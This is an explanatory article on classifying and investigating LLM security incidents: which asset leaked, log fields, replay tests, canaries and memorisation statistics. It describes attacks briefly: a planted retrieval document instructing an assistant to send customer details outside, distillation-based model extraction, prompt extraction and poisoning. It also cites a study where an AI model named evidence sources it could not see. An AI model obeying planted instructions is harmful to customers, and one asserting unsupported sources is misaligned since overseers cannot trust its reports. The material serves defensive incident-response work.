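# Classifying what an LLM security incident has compromised: model function, training data, system prompt or retrieval store

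## What can an exposure of an LLM system compromise?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that computes a likely continuation of the text it receives. Companies build LLMs into customer-service assistants, search tools and office software, and supply them with instructions, document collections and links to other programs. An exposure is any event in which an outsider or an unauthorized insider obtains something the system's operators meant to withhold.

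An exposure of an LLM system can compromise four assets. The model function is the model's mapping from inputs to outputs. The training data are the texts used to train the model. The system prompt is the set of instructions that an operator places before the user's message and usually hides from the user. The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents from which the system copies passages while it prepares an answer. A leaked paragraph on a customer's screen may have come from the training data, the system prompt or the retrieval store, and different people must repair the damage in each case.

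### One request through a customer-service assistant

A hypothetical furniture retailer has an assistant on its website. The retailer rents the model from an AI company, which trained the model and runs it on its own servers. The AI company is the provider and the retailer is the deployer. A customer writes that her sofa arrived with a torn cushion and asks for a refund.

Her message goes first to the retailer's application, an ordinary server program that holds the system prompt. This prompt might be two pages of instructions to be polite, talk only about furniture, grant refunds up to a certain sum and pass larger claims to staff. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), observe that developers write such instructions carefully and that the instructions may be relevant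 to security, which gives an attacker a reason to want them.

The application then searches the retrieval store. It converts the question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, and looks for stored passages with similar numbers. This arrangement is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Suppose the search finds the public returns policy, the customer's order record and an internal memo about weak seams in one batch of cushions.

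Next, the application joins the system prompt, retrieved passages, earlier messages and new question into a single text, called the context. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same arrangement in a fictional financial assistant. They attribute many of the security problems of LLM applications to it, because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. The retailer's refund limit and its embarrassing memo are now in the same text as the customer's complaint, and any of it can appear in the answer. Hidden context is everything in this text that the customer is not meant to see, which includes more than the system prompt.

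The context travels to the provider's servers, where the model computes a reply. The model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has set, carry the two remaining assets. Training data can leave by two exits. The training set itself sits in the provider's storage, where a thief may copy it like any other file. The weights can also store some training texts in a form from which the model can reproduce them, which researchers call memorisation. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, define what an attacker can extract by this second exit as

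$$E(M) = \{ d \in D_{train} : \exists p \in P \text{ such that } \mathrm{sim}(M(p), d) > \tau \}.$$

Under this definition, a training text $d$ counts as extracted if at least one of the attacker's prompts $p$ makes the model $M$ produce output whose similarity to $d$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The definition suits a bare model but is poorly suited to the retailer's assistant, whose output also depends on the system prompt and the retrieved passages. If the provider collected the returns policy from a public web page for training, a copy fetched from the retrieval store would count as extracted training data even if the model had memorised none of it.

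For the model function, Zhao and colleagues describe an attacker who sends $N$ prompts $x_1, \dots, x_N$, records the model's answers $M(x_1), \dots, M(x_N)$, and then trains a second model to give the same answers. If $f_\theta$ is the attacker's model with weights $\theta$, training looks for the weights that bring the average gap between the two models' answers to its minimum:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big).$$

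Here $\ell$ measures how far the copy's answer is from the recorded one. Training one model on another's outputs is a standard technique called distillation, and doing it without permission is function extraction.

The reply goes back through the application to the customer, and either company, or both, may keep a log of the exchange.

Model function differs from the other three because a single reply does not compromise it. Each answer that a retailer's chatbot gives a customer is a small sample of what the model does, and the retailer wants the customer to have it. The loss begins when somebody collects enough answers to train another model. One screenshot therefore cannot prove that somebody has copied the model, although it can prove that a memo leaked.

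| Asset | Where it sits | Who controls it | Who suffers if it leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model function | In the weights, and in small samples in every answer | Provider | The provider, whose rival gets the capability cheaply |
| Training data | In the provider's storage, and partly in the weights | Provider, or the deployer for data it supplied for further training | People and rights holders whose texts are in the set, then the provider |
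| System prompt | In the deployer's application, and in the context of each request | Deployer | The deployer |
| Retrieval store | In the deployer's database, with fetched passages in the context | Deployer | The deployer, and the customers and staff whom the documents name |

The people in the second row may never have heard of the assistant, since their details need only have appeared in the training set. Zhao and colleagues single out email addresses and phone numbers as especially prone to extraction because of their distinctive format.

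### Disclosure and tampering

Each of these losses is a loss of confidentiality, meaning that someone has read or copied something without authorization. An attacker who inserts false records into a training set, or a misleading document into a retrieval store, has instead tampered with the system and may have learned nothing from it. This kind of tampering is usually called poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues separate the two by the attacker's aim. An integrity violation forces the system to produce what the attacker wants, while a privacy compromise gives the attacker restricted information.

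Exposure and poisoning also call for different repairs. For poisoning, the *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) recommends removing the bad data, rebuilding the embeddings and rolling the model back to a secure version. The guide comes from the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry project under the standards body OASIS. These steps don't help with an exposure in which a stranger has already read a memo.

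A single incident can involve both tampering and exposure. The NIST index of attacks on generative AI lists prompt injection (input that overrides the operator's instructions) and backdoor poisoning (training a hidden trigger into the model) under both integrity and privacy. For example, an attacker might plant a document in the retailer's retrieval store that tells the assistant to send a customer's details to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the attacker has tampered with the store and exposed the customer's details. A responder who records only "prompt injection" leaves out what was compromised.

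### What the provider and the deployer can each inspect

Different organisations often collect the data, train the model, host it and build the application, so the evidence about an exposure is scattered among them. Vassilev and colleagues find this division of work more typical of generative AI than of older predictive systems.

The provider has the weights, the training set and all its customers' traffic, so only the provider can notice one party gathering answers through many accounts. It also receives the retailer's system prompt and retrieved passages in each request, though how long it may keep them depends on the contract. It does not have the retrieval store, so it cannot tell what else the retailer keeps there or which employees and customers may read which document.

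The retailer can open its own system prompt, search its own retrieval store, check the access rules and read its application's logs, but it cannot search the training set for the leaked sentence or see any traffic other than its own.

Function extraction through a deployer's website can be hard for both the provider and the deployer to recognise. The thief's questions look to the provider like traffic from one paying customer, the furniture retailer, and may look to the retailer like unusual questions from many visitors. The thief also copies something slightly different from the provider's model, because the retailer's instructions and documents have shaped every answer.

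The Coalition for Secure AI divides responsibilities between providers and consumers. Providers, including model developers, agent developers and API hosts, are responsible for the model's robustness, its safety training, the infrastructure that runs it and standard guardrails. Consumers, meaning application developers and the organisations that use their products, are responsible for prompts and context, filtering in the application, compliance monitoring and incident detection. Incident detection is difficult for a deployer to do alone. A deployer can detect strange text in an answer, but two of the four assets belong to the provider, and without the provider's help the deployer can seldom tell whether either has leaked.

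Other arrangements change what each company can inspect. Some developers publish their model's weights, and a retailer that downloads them and runs the model itself will hold all the logs, but usually not the training set. A retailer that fine-tunes a model, which means training it further on its own material, has supplied part of the training data and can search that part. An AI company that runs its own chatbot on its own model may be able to inspect everything.

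### Cases at the edges

Anyone who steals a model's weights has its complete function and can run it without permission. The training data may also be compromised, because the thief can search the model for memorised texts at leisure, with no provider monitoring the queries. Zhao and colleagues judge that recovering all the parameters of a billion-parameter model through queries remains impractical, although an attacker may recover parts. A full set of stolen weights therefore points to a break-in or an insider rather than function extraction, and the storage system is the place to investigate.

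Hidden reasoning is harder to classify. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers often withhold the raw text of those steps. The model produces this text, so it belongs to neither the system prompt nor the retrieval store. But it is part of the context while the model completes its answer, and it may repeat a confidential instruction or a retrieved passage word for word. It makes sense to treat a single leaked reasoning text as hidden context and to check what it quotes. If someone has collected reasoning texts in bulk, the incident may also involve function extraction, because these texts are good material for training a copy of the model.

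Long-term memory, the notes that an assistant keeps about a user between sessions, works much like a retrieval store because the application saves text, searches it later and copies it into the context. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced with the security non-profit OWASP (the Open Worldwide Application Security Project), also treats AI memory and document retrieval as resting on the same technology. Exposing the retailer's memo embarrasses the retailer, but a memory that appears in a stranger's session harms the user it was saved about.

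If a deployer follows the Coalition for Secure AI's framework and records prompts, outputs and retrieved documents, anyone who steals the conversation log gets the system prompt and many passages from the retrieval store without querying the model. The log also contains what users typed, which is none of the four assets and needs its own entry in the incident record. The Coalition warns that operators may later use this input as training data for future models, and asks them to track where it goes.

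An exposed system prompt can also compromise credentials, such as a database password that a developer has pasted into it. SC Media reports that OWASP advises developers to keep credentials out of hidden context and to assume that outsiders can discover whatever is in it. A leaked password is a more serious problem than the leaked prompt. If it opens the retrieval store, every document there may have been exposed, even if the assistant never quoted one, and an investigator has to find out whether anybody used the password.

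### How published schemes divide the ground

Several bodies have published classifications that an investigator might use, but their categories differ. Some are based on the attacker's goal, and others on the weakness that let the attacker in.

In a survey published at the data-mining conference KDD in 2025, Zhao and colleagues sort attacks into three classes by target: functionality extraction, training data extraction and prompt-targeted attacks. They define prompt theft as finding a prompt that resembles the original and makes the model behave in much the same way on a set of test inputs. A close reconstruction therefore counts as well as a verbatim copy, which is sensible when the prompt is a commercial secret. However, the survey has no class for retrieval, although retrieved documents are often the most sensitive texts in a deployed system. Anyone using this scheme to classify the retailer's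 leaked memo would have to mislabel it as a prompt or training data.

The Coalition for Secure AI offers five domains, for incidents involving data, the model, deployment, infrastructure and user interaction. Copied behaviour and stolen weights share one entry, "Model Theft/Extraction", although they are different events with different evidence. The entry's definition covers duplicating or stealing weights and architecture, but its example is a person who reverse-engineers a chatbot to replicate its behaviour. Training data falls under two entries, depending on how it got out. The framework uses "model inversion" when the text came out through the model's responses, and "data leakage" when hackers reached the stored medical records used to train a model. This distinction is useful, but "model inversion" is an unhelpful name, because a reader who knows the survey's vocabulary will look for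 "training data extraction" and may not realise that the two are the same.

The framework has no separate entry for the system prompt or the retrieval store. Its chapter on monitoring mentions "prompt leakage" as something that monitoring for prompt injection can reveal, and its definition of data leakage is broad enough to cover documents stolen from a retrieval store. These gaps matter because the framework directs responders to classify an incident by these categories during initial triage, and its example playbooks include a single one for "Model/Data Exfiltration or Leakage". A team that follows the framework exactly could finish triage with the label "model theft" and still not know whether any weights were stolen.

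OWASP ranks the ten most serious risks in LLM applications, and its list is probably the one developers know best. OWASP (2026) describes the current edition as grounded in thousands of real incidents. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security company Invicti, quotes the guide at length and reports 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The incident data carry a quarter of the weight in the ranking, and a vote among practitioners carries the rest.

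OWASP's list sorts risks by the weakness a developer should fix, so it groups function extraction, or model cloning, with attacks that crash a service or run up its bill. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* puts them together because they all depend on an application that lets users make excessive and uncontrolled requests. Model cloning remains under that heading in 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The grouping is useful to a developer setting rate limits, but it is little help to an investigator who wants to know what a thief took, because an overloaded server and a copied model have almost nothing in common as losses.

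The 2026 edition also replaced "System Prompt Leakage" with "Hidden Context Exposure". The new entry covers the system prompt, developer instructions, descriptions of tools that the model may call, and policy text that the application has retrieved. *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026* (Meiri, 2026) adds user roles and permission models. The broader entry is an improvement, because someone who extracts the system prompt will often get other text in the context too. However, it overlaps with "Vector and Embedding Weaknesses", a separate entry that includes cases where one customer of a shared system can infer the contents of another's documents even though the login controls work. A retrieved policy that appears in an answer could therefore belong to either entry. A third entry, "Sensitive Information Disclosure", covers confidential data that escape through any unauthorised channel,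 and Invicti notes that a credential in the context falls under both this entry and "Hidden Context Exposure".

Vassilev and colleagues use the broadest category, "privacy compromise", which covers the training data, the weights, the architecture and the knowledge base of a retrieval system. Under this category, their index of attacks on generative AI mixes things an attacker might take, such as prompts, with ways of taking them, such as prompt injection. They write in the text that model extraction applies to generative AI, and give it as an example of a privacy compromise, but they omit it from the index, so someone who consulted only the index might conclude that NIST had left function extraction out.

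MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, also distinguishes the route by which an asset was taken. The ATLAS techniques cited in the Japanese translation of OWASP's 2025 entry on unbounded consumption, *LLM10:2025 無制限の消費 (Unbounded Consumption)*, include "Exfiltration via ML Inference API" and "Exfiltration via Cyber Means". The first covers assets taken through the model's own interface, and the second covers assets taken by ordinary intrusion. It is useful for an incident record to note both the asset and the route, because training data revealed in a model's answer and training data copied from a disk require different searches.

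| Asset | Zhao and colleagues | Coalition for Secure AI | OWASP, 2026 list | Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model function | Functionality extraction | Model theft/extraction, together with stolen weights | Unbounded consumption | Model extraction, in the text but not in the generative AI index |
| Training data | Training data extraction | Model inversion, or data leakage if taken from storage | Sensitive information disclosure, if the data are confidential | Data extraction, membership inference (testing whether a text was in the training set) |
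| System prompt | Prompt-targeted attacks | No entry of its own | Hidden context exposure | Prompt extraction |
| Retrieval store | No class | No entry of its own, though data leakage is wide enough | Vector and embedding weaknesses, or hidden context exposure | Part of the definition of privacy compromise |

OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four source lists to controls in 25 frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS. A company can use it to find out which safeguards it lacks, but not to determine where a leaked paragraph came from, because the company must already have classified the vulnerability to look it up.

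Suppose the customer with the torn cushion posts a screenshot of the assistant quoting the memo about weak seams and the retailer's refund limit. This is hidden context exposure under OWASP's list, very likely sensitive information disclosure, and perhaps also a weakness in the retrieval layer. All of these labels can be correct, and a company may need them for its reports. To decide what to do, the retailer needs to classify each asset separately as exposed, not exposed, or not yet determined.

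If the refund limit appears only in the system prompt, then at least part of the prompt has leaked. The memo is in the retrieval store, so the store is the most likely source, and the retailer must find out whether other documents leaked too. But if the retailer also fine-tuned the model on old support files, the memo could have come from the weights, and someone would have to test for that before ruling training data in or out. The screenshot isn't evidence either way about whether the model function was compromised. Only the request records could settle that, and the provider holds most of them.

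## How can an investigator tell which part of the system leaked text came from?

Suppose a visitor asks the furniture retailer's assistant for the phone number of the delivery depot, and the assistant prints a mobile number. The visitor calls it and reaches a man who bought a table from the retailer in the spring. He complains, the visitor sends in a screenshot, and the retailer has to find out why the assistant printed his number.

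A leaked phone number may have come from a retrieved delivery record, the system prompt, an earlier conversation or the model's weights. The model may also have made up a number that happens to belong to a real person. Real cases are just as ambiguous from the outside. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot on WhatsApp Leaks Private Phone Number in Privacy Breach* (2025) reports that Meta's assistant gave a user a private individual's number as the contact for a train company. A Meta spokesperson, quoted in *Meta AI says man's number is a company helpline*, said the number was publicly available online and had the same first five digits as the real helpline. Both facts are consistent with recall from training data and with a bad guess. In *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* (2026), the journalist Matt Novak describes getting his own former number from ChatGPT. It seems to have come from a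 web search that found a public-records request he had made in 2016.

The right repair depends on where the leaked text came from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, point out that a defence against memorisation won't stop a retrieval store from serving documents to the wrong people, and that access controls on retrieval won't protect a secret in the system prompt. To find the source, the retailer should first preserve the evidence and find out whether the text went through the model at all. It can then search the places the text might have come from, rerun the request with parts of the system removed, and check whether the model invented the number.

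### Copying the evidence before anyone changes it

On its security blog, Microsoft tells responders to put containment before investigation and to run the investigation in parallel. The Coalition for Secure AI calls for forensic copies before containment, including copies of the vector database (the index of embeddings behind a retrieval store) and the model weights.

Only some containment measures destroy evidence, so these instructions conflict less than they seem to. Cutting the assistant's connection to the customer records stops further leaks and leaves every file unchanged. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends reversible steps like this. Deleting the delivery record or rebuilding the index removes what the investigator needs to examine. The Coalition's own containment measures for assistants with memory include resetting the memory and purging the conversation history, and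 a responder who started there could permanently lose the past conversations. The retailer should disconnect the assistant from the records first, then copy the evidence, then clean up.

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) ranks evidence by how quickly it decays. The working memory of the processors that run the model decays fastest, and investigators are very unlikely to recover it with current tools. The assembled context is next, and it usually disappears with the request unless the serving software logs it. Logs, retrieval stores and saved agent memory last longer, and the weights and training data are the most stable. For a leaked phone number, the context is the most useful of these, so the outcome often depends on whether a developer set up logging for it before the incident.

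The retailer cannot copy the weights of a rented model, and the provider may update or retire the model before anyone investigates. Dehghantanha and Homayoun want providers to offer model version attestation, a verifiable and timestamped link between an output and the exact model, configuration, retrieval state and serving context that produced it. They say the field still lacks this capability. For now, the retailer can record the version name the provider reported and ask the provider, on the first day, to keep that version and the request records available.

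A copy of the index shows only what the index contained at the time of copying. If the leak happened on Sunday and the copy dates from Tuesday, the investigator also needs the record of changes in between. Each copy should have a note of who made it and when, and a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.

Companies that run a model on their own machines do not necessarily have better records. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) compares popular programs for running models locally and reports that LM Studio keeps structured chat logs, while llama.cpp may leave no prompt history on the disk. In that case, an investigator would have to capture the computer's live memory and search its command history.

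### The log fields that decide the case

The Coalition for Secure AI lists twelve fields that an AI system's logs should contain. Some of them, such as response time, are mainly useful for detecting attacks. These six do most of the work in tracing leaked text:

| Field | What it can establish | What remains undecided without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | What the user typed and, if the log holds the full request, everything in the context | Whether the user supplied the text, and whether it was in the context at all |
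| Completion | That the model produced the text, when, and in what words | Whether a screenshot is genuine, and how many other people received the same text |
| Retrieved documents | Which passages the application copied into the context | Whether the retrieval store supplied the text or merely contains it |
| Tool calls | What the model fetched from other programs or sent to them | Whether the text came from a live database or a web search, or left by a route other than the answer |
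| Model version | Which model a replay should use | Whether a replay failed because the model had changed |
| Session or trace identifier | Which entries belong to one request, and what came earlier in the conversation | Whether text in another record ever reached this request |

The Coalition's list has no separate field for the system prompt. Its prompt field covers the "raw input text or structured request", which a developer could reasonably read as the customer's question alone. The omission is probably an oversight, because the Coalition says elsewhere that being able to retrieve the system prompt is essential, but a team that builds its logs from the list could end up not recording the system prompt. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre explicitly asks for the system prompt's version. It also asks for a record of whether the access controls allowed or blocked each retrieval. If that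 record shows that the controls let an anonymous visitor's request retrieve a customer's delivery note, the retailer knows both where the leaked text came from and that the access controls failed.

A list of document identifiers helps only if an investigator can still match each identifier to its text. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 64 cases from the saved logs of AI agents working in a simulated bank. Two language models read the evidence and tried to identify where a value, such as an account number, had appeared earlier and which record the agent had cited for it, using a short code. In one condition, the researchers withheld the table that matched codes to records.

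Without the table, Anthropic's Sonnet model still found every place where the value had occurred. But 28 of the cases required the missing table, and in 26 of those Sonnet named a cited source anyway. Twenty-two of these answers happened to be right, but nobody reading all 26 could have picked out the four wrong ones, and a customer's lawyer may well ask how the retailer knows the source. With the table, both models gave more answers that the evidence supported.

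For the retailer, this means logging the retrieved passage itself, or at least the document's version number alongside its identifier. It is also a reason to be careful with AI tools that summarise evidence. The Coalition suggests using them but warns that attackers can target forensic tools too. That is a concern here because the logs of a prompt injection contain the injected instructions.

Privacy is a good reason to log less. Microsoft acknowledges that minimal logging, short retention and anonymised inputs leave less evidence for an investigation, and it advises organisations to settle the trade-off before an incident. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre suggests storing either a hash of the prompt with some metadata or a redacted copy with personal details masked. Neither is much use for tracing a phone number, because a hash can only confirm a complete text that the investigator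 already has, and masking removes the digits. The retailer could instead replace each phone number with a code computed from the number and a secret key. The same number would always get the same code, so an investigator with the key could search for one customer without being able to read everyone else's details.

### Did the text go through the model?

The investigator should start with the log of completions. If the number appears there in the visitor's session, the assistant printed it and the screenshot is genuine. A second leak could still have happened by another route, such as a tool call. For example, an assistant that can send email might put a customer's details into a message, so the investigator has to search the tool call records as well.

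If the text is in neither log, somebody may have taken it straight from storage. An investigator can then check the same records as in any other break-in, such as database queries, logins and unexpected uploads. The form of the leaked material can also help, though a single sentence with a phone number in it could have come from almost anywhere. Ten thousand customer records in the database's own column order, including fields that the application never sends to the model, almost certainly came from the database.

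An empty search means little if the log is incomplete. The retailer may keep completions for only thirty days, or someone with a stolen access key may have bypassed the retailer's application and sent requests directly to the provider, in which case only the provider would have a record of them. Such requests could reach a model that the retailer had fine-tuned, but would not normally reach the retailer's retrieval store.

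In the example, the completion log contains the man's number in the right session and at the right time, so the text went through the model.

### Searching the context and then each store

A model computes its answer only from its weights and its context, so the logged context is the most informative record. If the log is complete and the leaked text is not in it, the system prompt, the retrieval store and old conversations did not supply the text to this request, even if they contain it. The model either reproduced the text from its weights or made it up, or, occasionally, the application added it. An application can paste text into an answer after the model has finished, or serve an answer saved from another user's session. An investigator can detect either by comparing the model's raw output with what the user saw.

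If the number is in the context, the next step is to find which part it was in. If it was in a retrieved passage, the application put a customer's personal data into a conversation with a stranger. That is a fault regardless of what the model did next, and the retailer can start fixing it immediately. Finding the number in the passage does not quite prove that the model copied it from there, because the weights might also contain it.

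Often the log does not contain the whole context, and the investigator has to search the stores one by one:

1. **The system prompt's version history.** A developer may have pasted a real conversation into the prompt as an example of good service. Only the version in force at the time of the request counts.
2. **The retrieval store.** The search should use the preserved copy and ordinary text matching, with the number in every format that staff might have typed. Searching by embedding is a poor way to find exact digits.
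3. **Past conversations.** These include earlier messages in the same session and any long-term memory that the application adds to the context. The visitor may have typed the number in the first place.
4. **The training set.** The retailer can search its own fine-tuning files, but it needs the provider to search the rest. When nobody can search the set, membership inference is a weaker substitute.

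Finding the leaked text in the system prompt, retrieval store or training data shows that it could have come from there. This evidence is weakest for the training data, because a model cannot reproduce most of what it was trained on. A failed search of the training data does not rule it out as the source either, because it may contain the same text with different spacing or in a slightly different version.

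The date of each match matters as much as the match itself. Yun and colleagues counted a record as a possible source only if it came before the action under investigation. In one case, a bank transfer confirmation repeated the account number but arrived too late to have been the source. The retailer will have the same problem because the leak itself creates new copies. The man's number is now in the conversation log and in the ticket for his complaint. If the retailer feeds old tickets into its retrieval store, a search a week later will find the number there too.

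Suppose the retailer's log holds identifiers for three retrieved passages but not their text. The preserved index shows that one was the delivery note for the man's table, which lists his number under "delivery contact". The number does not appear in any version of the system prompt or earlier in the conversation. However, the retailer fine-tuned the model last year on old support chats, two of which also include the number. The delivery note is the more likely source, but the number could also have come from the model's weights.

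### Running the request again with parts removed

A replay test reruns a logged request with one part of the system removed. The retailer needs four versions of the request and should run them on copies of the system, with tools disconnected so that no replay can email a customer or change an order.

| Version of the request | If the text reappears | If the text does not reappear |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | The test can reproduce the leak | The other three results are impossible to interpret |
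| Retrieval off | The leak does not depend on the retrieved passages | The passages contributed, by containing the text or by giving a cue for recall |
| System prompt replaced with a neutral one | The leak does not depend on the system prompt | The prompt contained the text, or its instructions led the model to produce it |
| Neither retrieval nor the original system prompt | The text came from the weights, the conversation or a guess | At least one of the removed parts contributed, but the weights may still hold the text |

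A removal test needs runs of the unchanged system for comparison, even when the request is already known to have leaked. Yun and colleagues ran a removal test on the one suitable incident in their data, and the incident did not recur in either of two runs. It also did not recur in two unchanged runs, so the test could not show whether the removal had any effect. Without the unchanged runs, they might have concluded that they had found the cause.

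Dehghantanha and Homayoun list many reasons why a replay may differ from the original, including changes to the model version, sampling settings, random seed, retrieval index, connected tools or the provider's routing. In their fictional example, a financial firm's assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm shows that a suspicious entry in its retrieval store does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which Dehghantanha and Homayoun rate as a medium-confidence finding. The provider traces the behaviour to poisoned fine-tuning data, which it can do because it can examine the model and its training examples.

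Suppose the furniture retailer runs each version twenty times, and the number appears 17 times with the request unchanged, 16 times with the system prompt replaced, and never with retrieval off or with both removed. The leak then depends on the retrieved passages and apparently not on the system prompt.

The argument still has a gap, because the delivery note also contains the man's name and order number, which could have cued the fine-tuned model to produce a phone number stored in its weights. The retailer can test this by restoring the note with a few digits of the phone number changed. If the assistant then prints the altered number, it is copying from the note. If it prints the original, the number must be coming from somewhere else, most likely the weights.

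### How many clean runs are enough?

Most LLM applications pick each next word partly at random, so a request may leak on one run and not on the next. If the text appears with probability $p$ on each independent run, the probability that it appears at least once in $n$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* to calculate how many attempts it would take to extract a memorised text. An investigator can use it to judge a series of negative results. If a memorised string would reappear in 10% of runs, the chance of twenty runs in a row without it is $0.9^{20}$, or about 12%. It would take 29 such runs to bring that chance below 5% and 44 to bring it below 1%. If the string would reappear in only 1% of runs, it would take 299 to bring the chance below 5%. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows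 the reappearance rate $p$ in advance.

The unchanged replays give an estimate of $p$. If the unchanged request leaks 17 times out of 20, luck cannot explain twenty clean runs with retrieval off. If it leaks only twice, twenty clean runs are much weaker evidence, because they would happen about one time in eight even if retrieval had nothing to do with the leak.

The use of repeated runs to measure memorisation goes back to *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024). Researchers at the time usually ran a prompt once, with the model generating the most probable word fragment at every step. Hayes and colleagues showed that this test could miss memorised text. In one example from Pythia 12B, a research model, the test failed because a single word fragment in the passage was only the second most probable. With random sampling,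 the model reproduced the passage 16.2% of the time.

If an investigator sets the model to take the most probable choice every time, twenty replays are nearly the same as one run repeated twenty times, and the formula does not apply. The replays should use the same settings as the original request, and the application must not serve saved answers. Anyone who can see the model's probabilities can use a quicker method from Hayes and colleagues, who calculate $p$ from a single query by multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces of the text. A provider can do this for its own model, but a deployer often cannot.

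Even many clean runs test only the prompt that the investigator tried, and a different prompt might still extract the number from the weights. Cooper and colleagues state that failing to extract a text is not evidence that it was absent from the training data.

The retailer can therefore record that this reply exposed the retrieval store but not the system prompt. It should record training data as not yet determined unless it tests the fine-tuned model separately. The model function is also undetermined, because one reply is not enough evidence to settle it.

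### Did the model invent the number?

If the search had found the number nowhere, a real person answering the phone would still not prove a leak. If one in ten possible mobile numbers is in use, one in ten randomly invented numbers will reach somebody. Reaching a customer by chance is much less likely. With 50,000 customers and a billion possible numbers, a random guess would reach one about once in 20,000 tries. (These figures are illustrative.) If the user had asked for a particular person's number and the model had given the correct one, chance would be a very unlikely explanation, unless the context already contained most of the digits.

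In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models the text that preceded a phone number in their training data and checked whether they completed the number correctly. The largest model did so in 118 cases, or 0.23% of the tests. In those cases, an average of 85% of the number overlapped with the prompt, compared with 18% when the model failed. Many of the successful prompts contained a fax number or extension that differed by only a digit or two. Successes almost vanished when the researchers restricted the test to prompts with little overlap.

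Luo and colleagues tested small, older multilingual models from the mGPT family, so their low rates may not hold for current systems. An investigator should still copy their check by comparing the leaked number with every number in the context, including near matches. For example, Meta's wrong number shared five digits with the real helpline, which makes a guess plausible. But the number was also on a public website, so an outsider cannot rule out training data.

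Reproducing a short text is weak evidence that a model memorised it. Cooper and colleagues gave OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, the beginnings of Wikipedia passages from its training set and of similar passages written later. The model reproduced the next ten tokens (the word fragments that models process) exactly for 7.54% of the training passages. For the later passages, which it could not have memorised, the rate was 1.84%, about a quarter as high. For 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. A phone number is usually closer to ten tokens long than to 50. The one-quarter ratio does not carry over directly to phone numbers, because digits are harder to predict than ordinary prose, but a ten-token match still does not prove memorisation.

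Cooper and colleagues recommend a matched comparison, running the same test on similar text that the model cannot have seen. The retailer could turn retrieval off and ask the fine-tuned model for the numbers of customers who joined after the fine-tuning. If it gets those right as often as the older customers' numbers, memorisation is not the explanation, and the digits are probably reaching the context by a route the investigator has missed. The comparison also guards against mistaking repetition for memorisation when a user pastes in a text and asks the model to repeat it, because capable models repeat unfamiliar text just as readily as training text.

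### Planting a different canary in each store

A canary is a unique string that a defender plants in one place so that its appearance elsewhere shows where a leak began. The retailer could put one random string in the system prompt, another in the internal memos and another in the fine-tuning files, and record where it put each one. For the customer records, it could add an invented customer with a phone number from a range that regulators reserve for fiction. If one of these strings turns up in an answer, the retailer can look up its origin without running any replays.

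A system prompt's canary should change with every version, so that a leaked copy also shows roughly when it leaked. In a retrieval store, the canary has to be in the passage itself, because the application copies passages rather than whole documents. A string on the first page of a manual won't appear in a leaked paragraph from the fifth. The list of canaries must stay out of anything that the retrieval store indexes. Otherwise, any canary could leak from the list, and finding one would no longer show where the text came from.

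A canary identifies where leaked text originated, but the model may have got the text from somewhere else. If the provider trains a later model on logged conversations, a canary from the system prompt could end up in that model's weights, and the investigator would need a replay to tell whether the leak came from the prompt or the weights. Dehghantanha and Homayoun count canary inspection among the techniques that provide indicators rather than automatic proof.

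The absence of a canary from the assistant's output is poor evidence that a store is safe. The man's delivery note contained no canary, and the assistant quoted only one line of it, so a canary elsewhere in the note might not have appeared either. An invented customer record will reveal bulk copying of records, but probably not a single wrong answer. Canaries in training data are the least likely to reveal a leak, since the model may never memorise them. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend them for testing how much a model memorises, which is probably a better use than tracing individual leaks.

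### Classifying from a written report alone

People who compile incident statistics usually work from a paragraph or two in a vulnerability database or news story, and seldom have logs. Lambros and Wilson (2026), in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, measured how well such descriptions can be sorted into OWASP's categories. Three language models (Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3) read the descriptions of 6,639 incidents and voted on a category for each. A human reviewer labelled 1,200 incidents as a gold set, or answer key.

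Precision, the share of incidents the models put in a category that belonged there, was 93% for prompt injection, 31% for hidden context exposure and 13% for vector and embedding weaknesses. The study uses the 2026 category names but the 2025 numbers (LLM07 for hidden context exposure and LLM08 for vector and embedding weaknesses), so it is safer to match its categories to the current list by name.

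Lambros and Wilson attribute the low figures to the models confusing certain categories. The models mixed up hidden context exposure with prompt injection, and many real incidents involve both, because an attacker may expose the hidden instructions to write a better injection. The models also confused the narrow category of vector and embedding weaknesses with data and model poisoning and with more general data integrity problems. For example, a short report that somebody "compromised the knowledge base" might describe a theft or a planted document.

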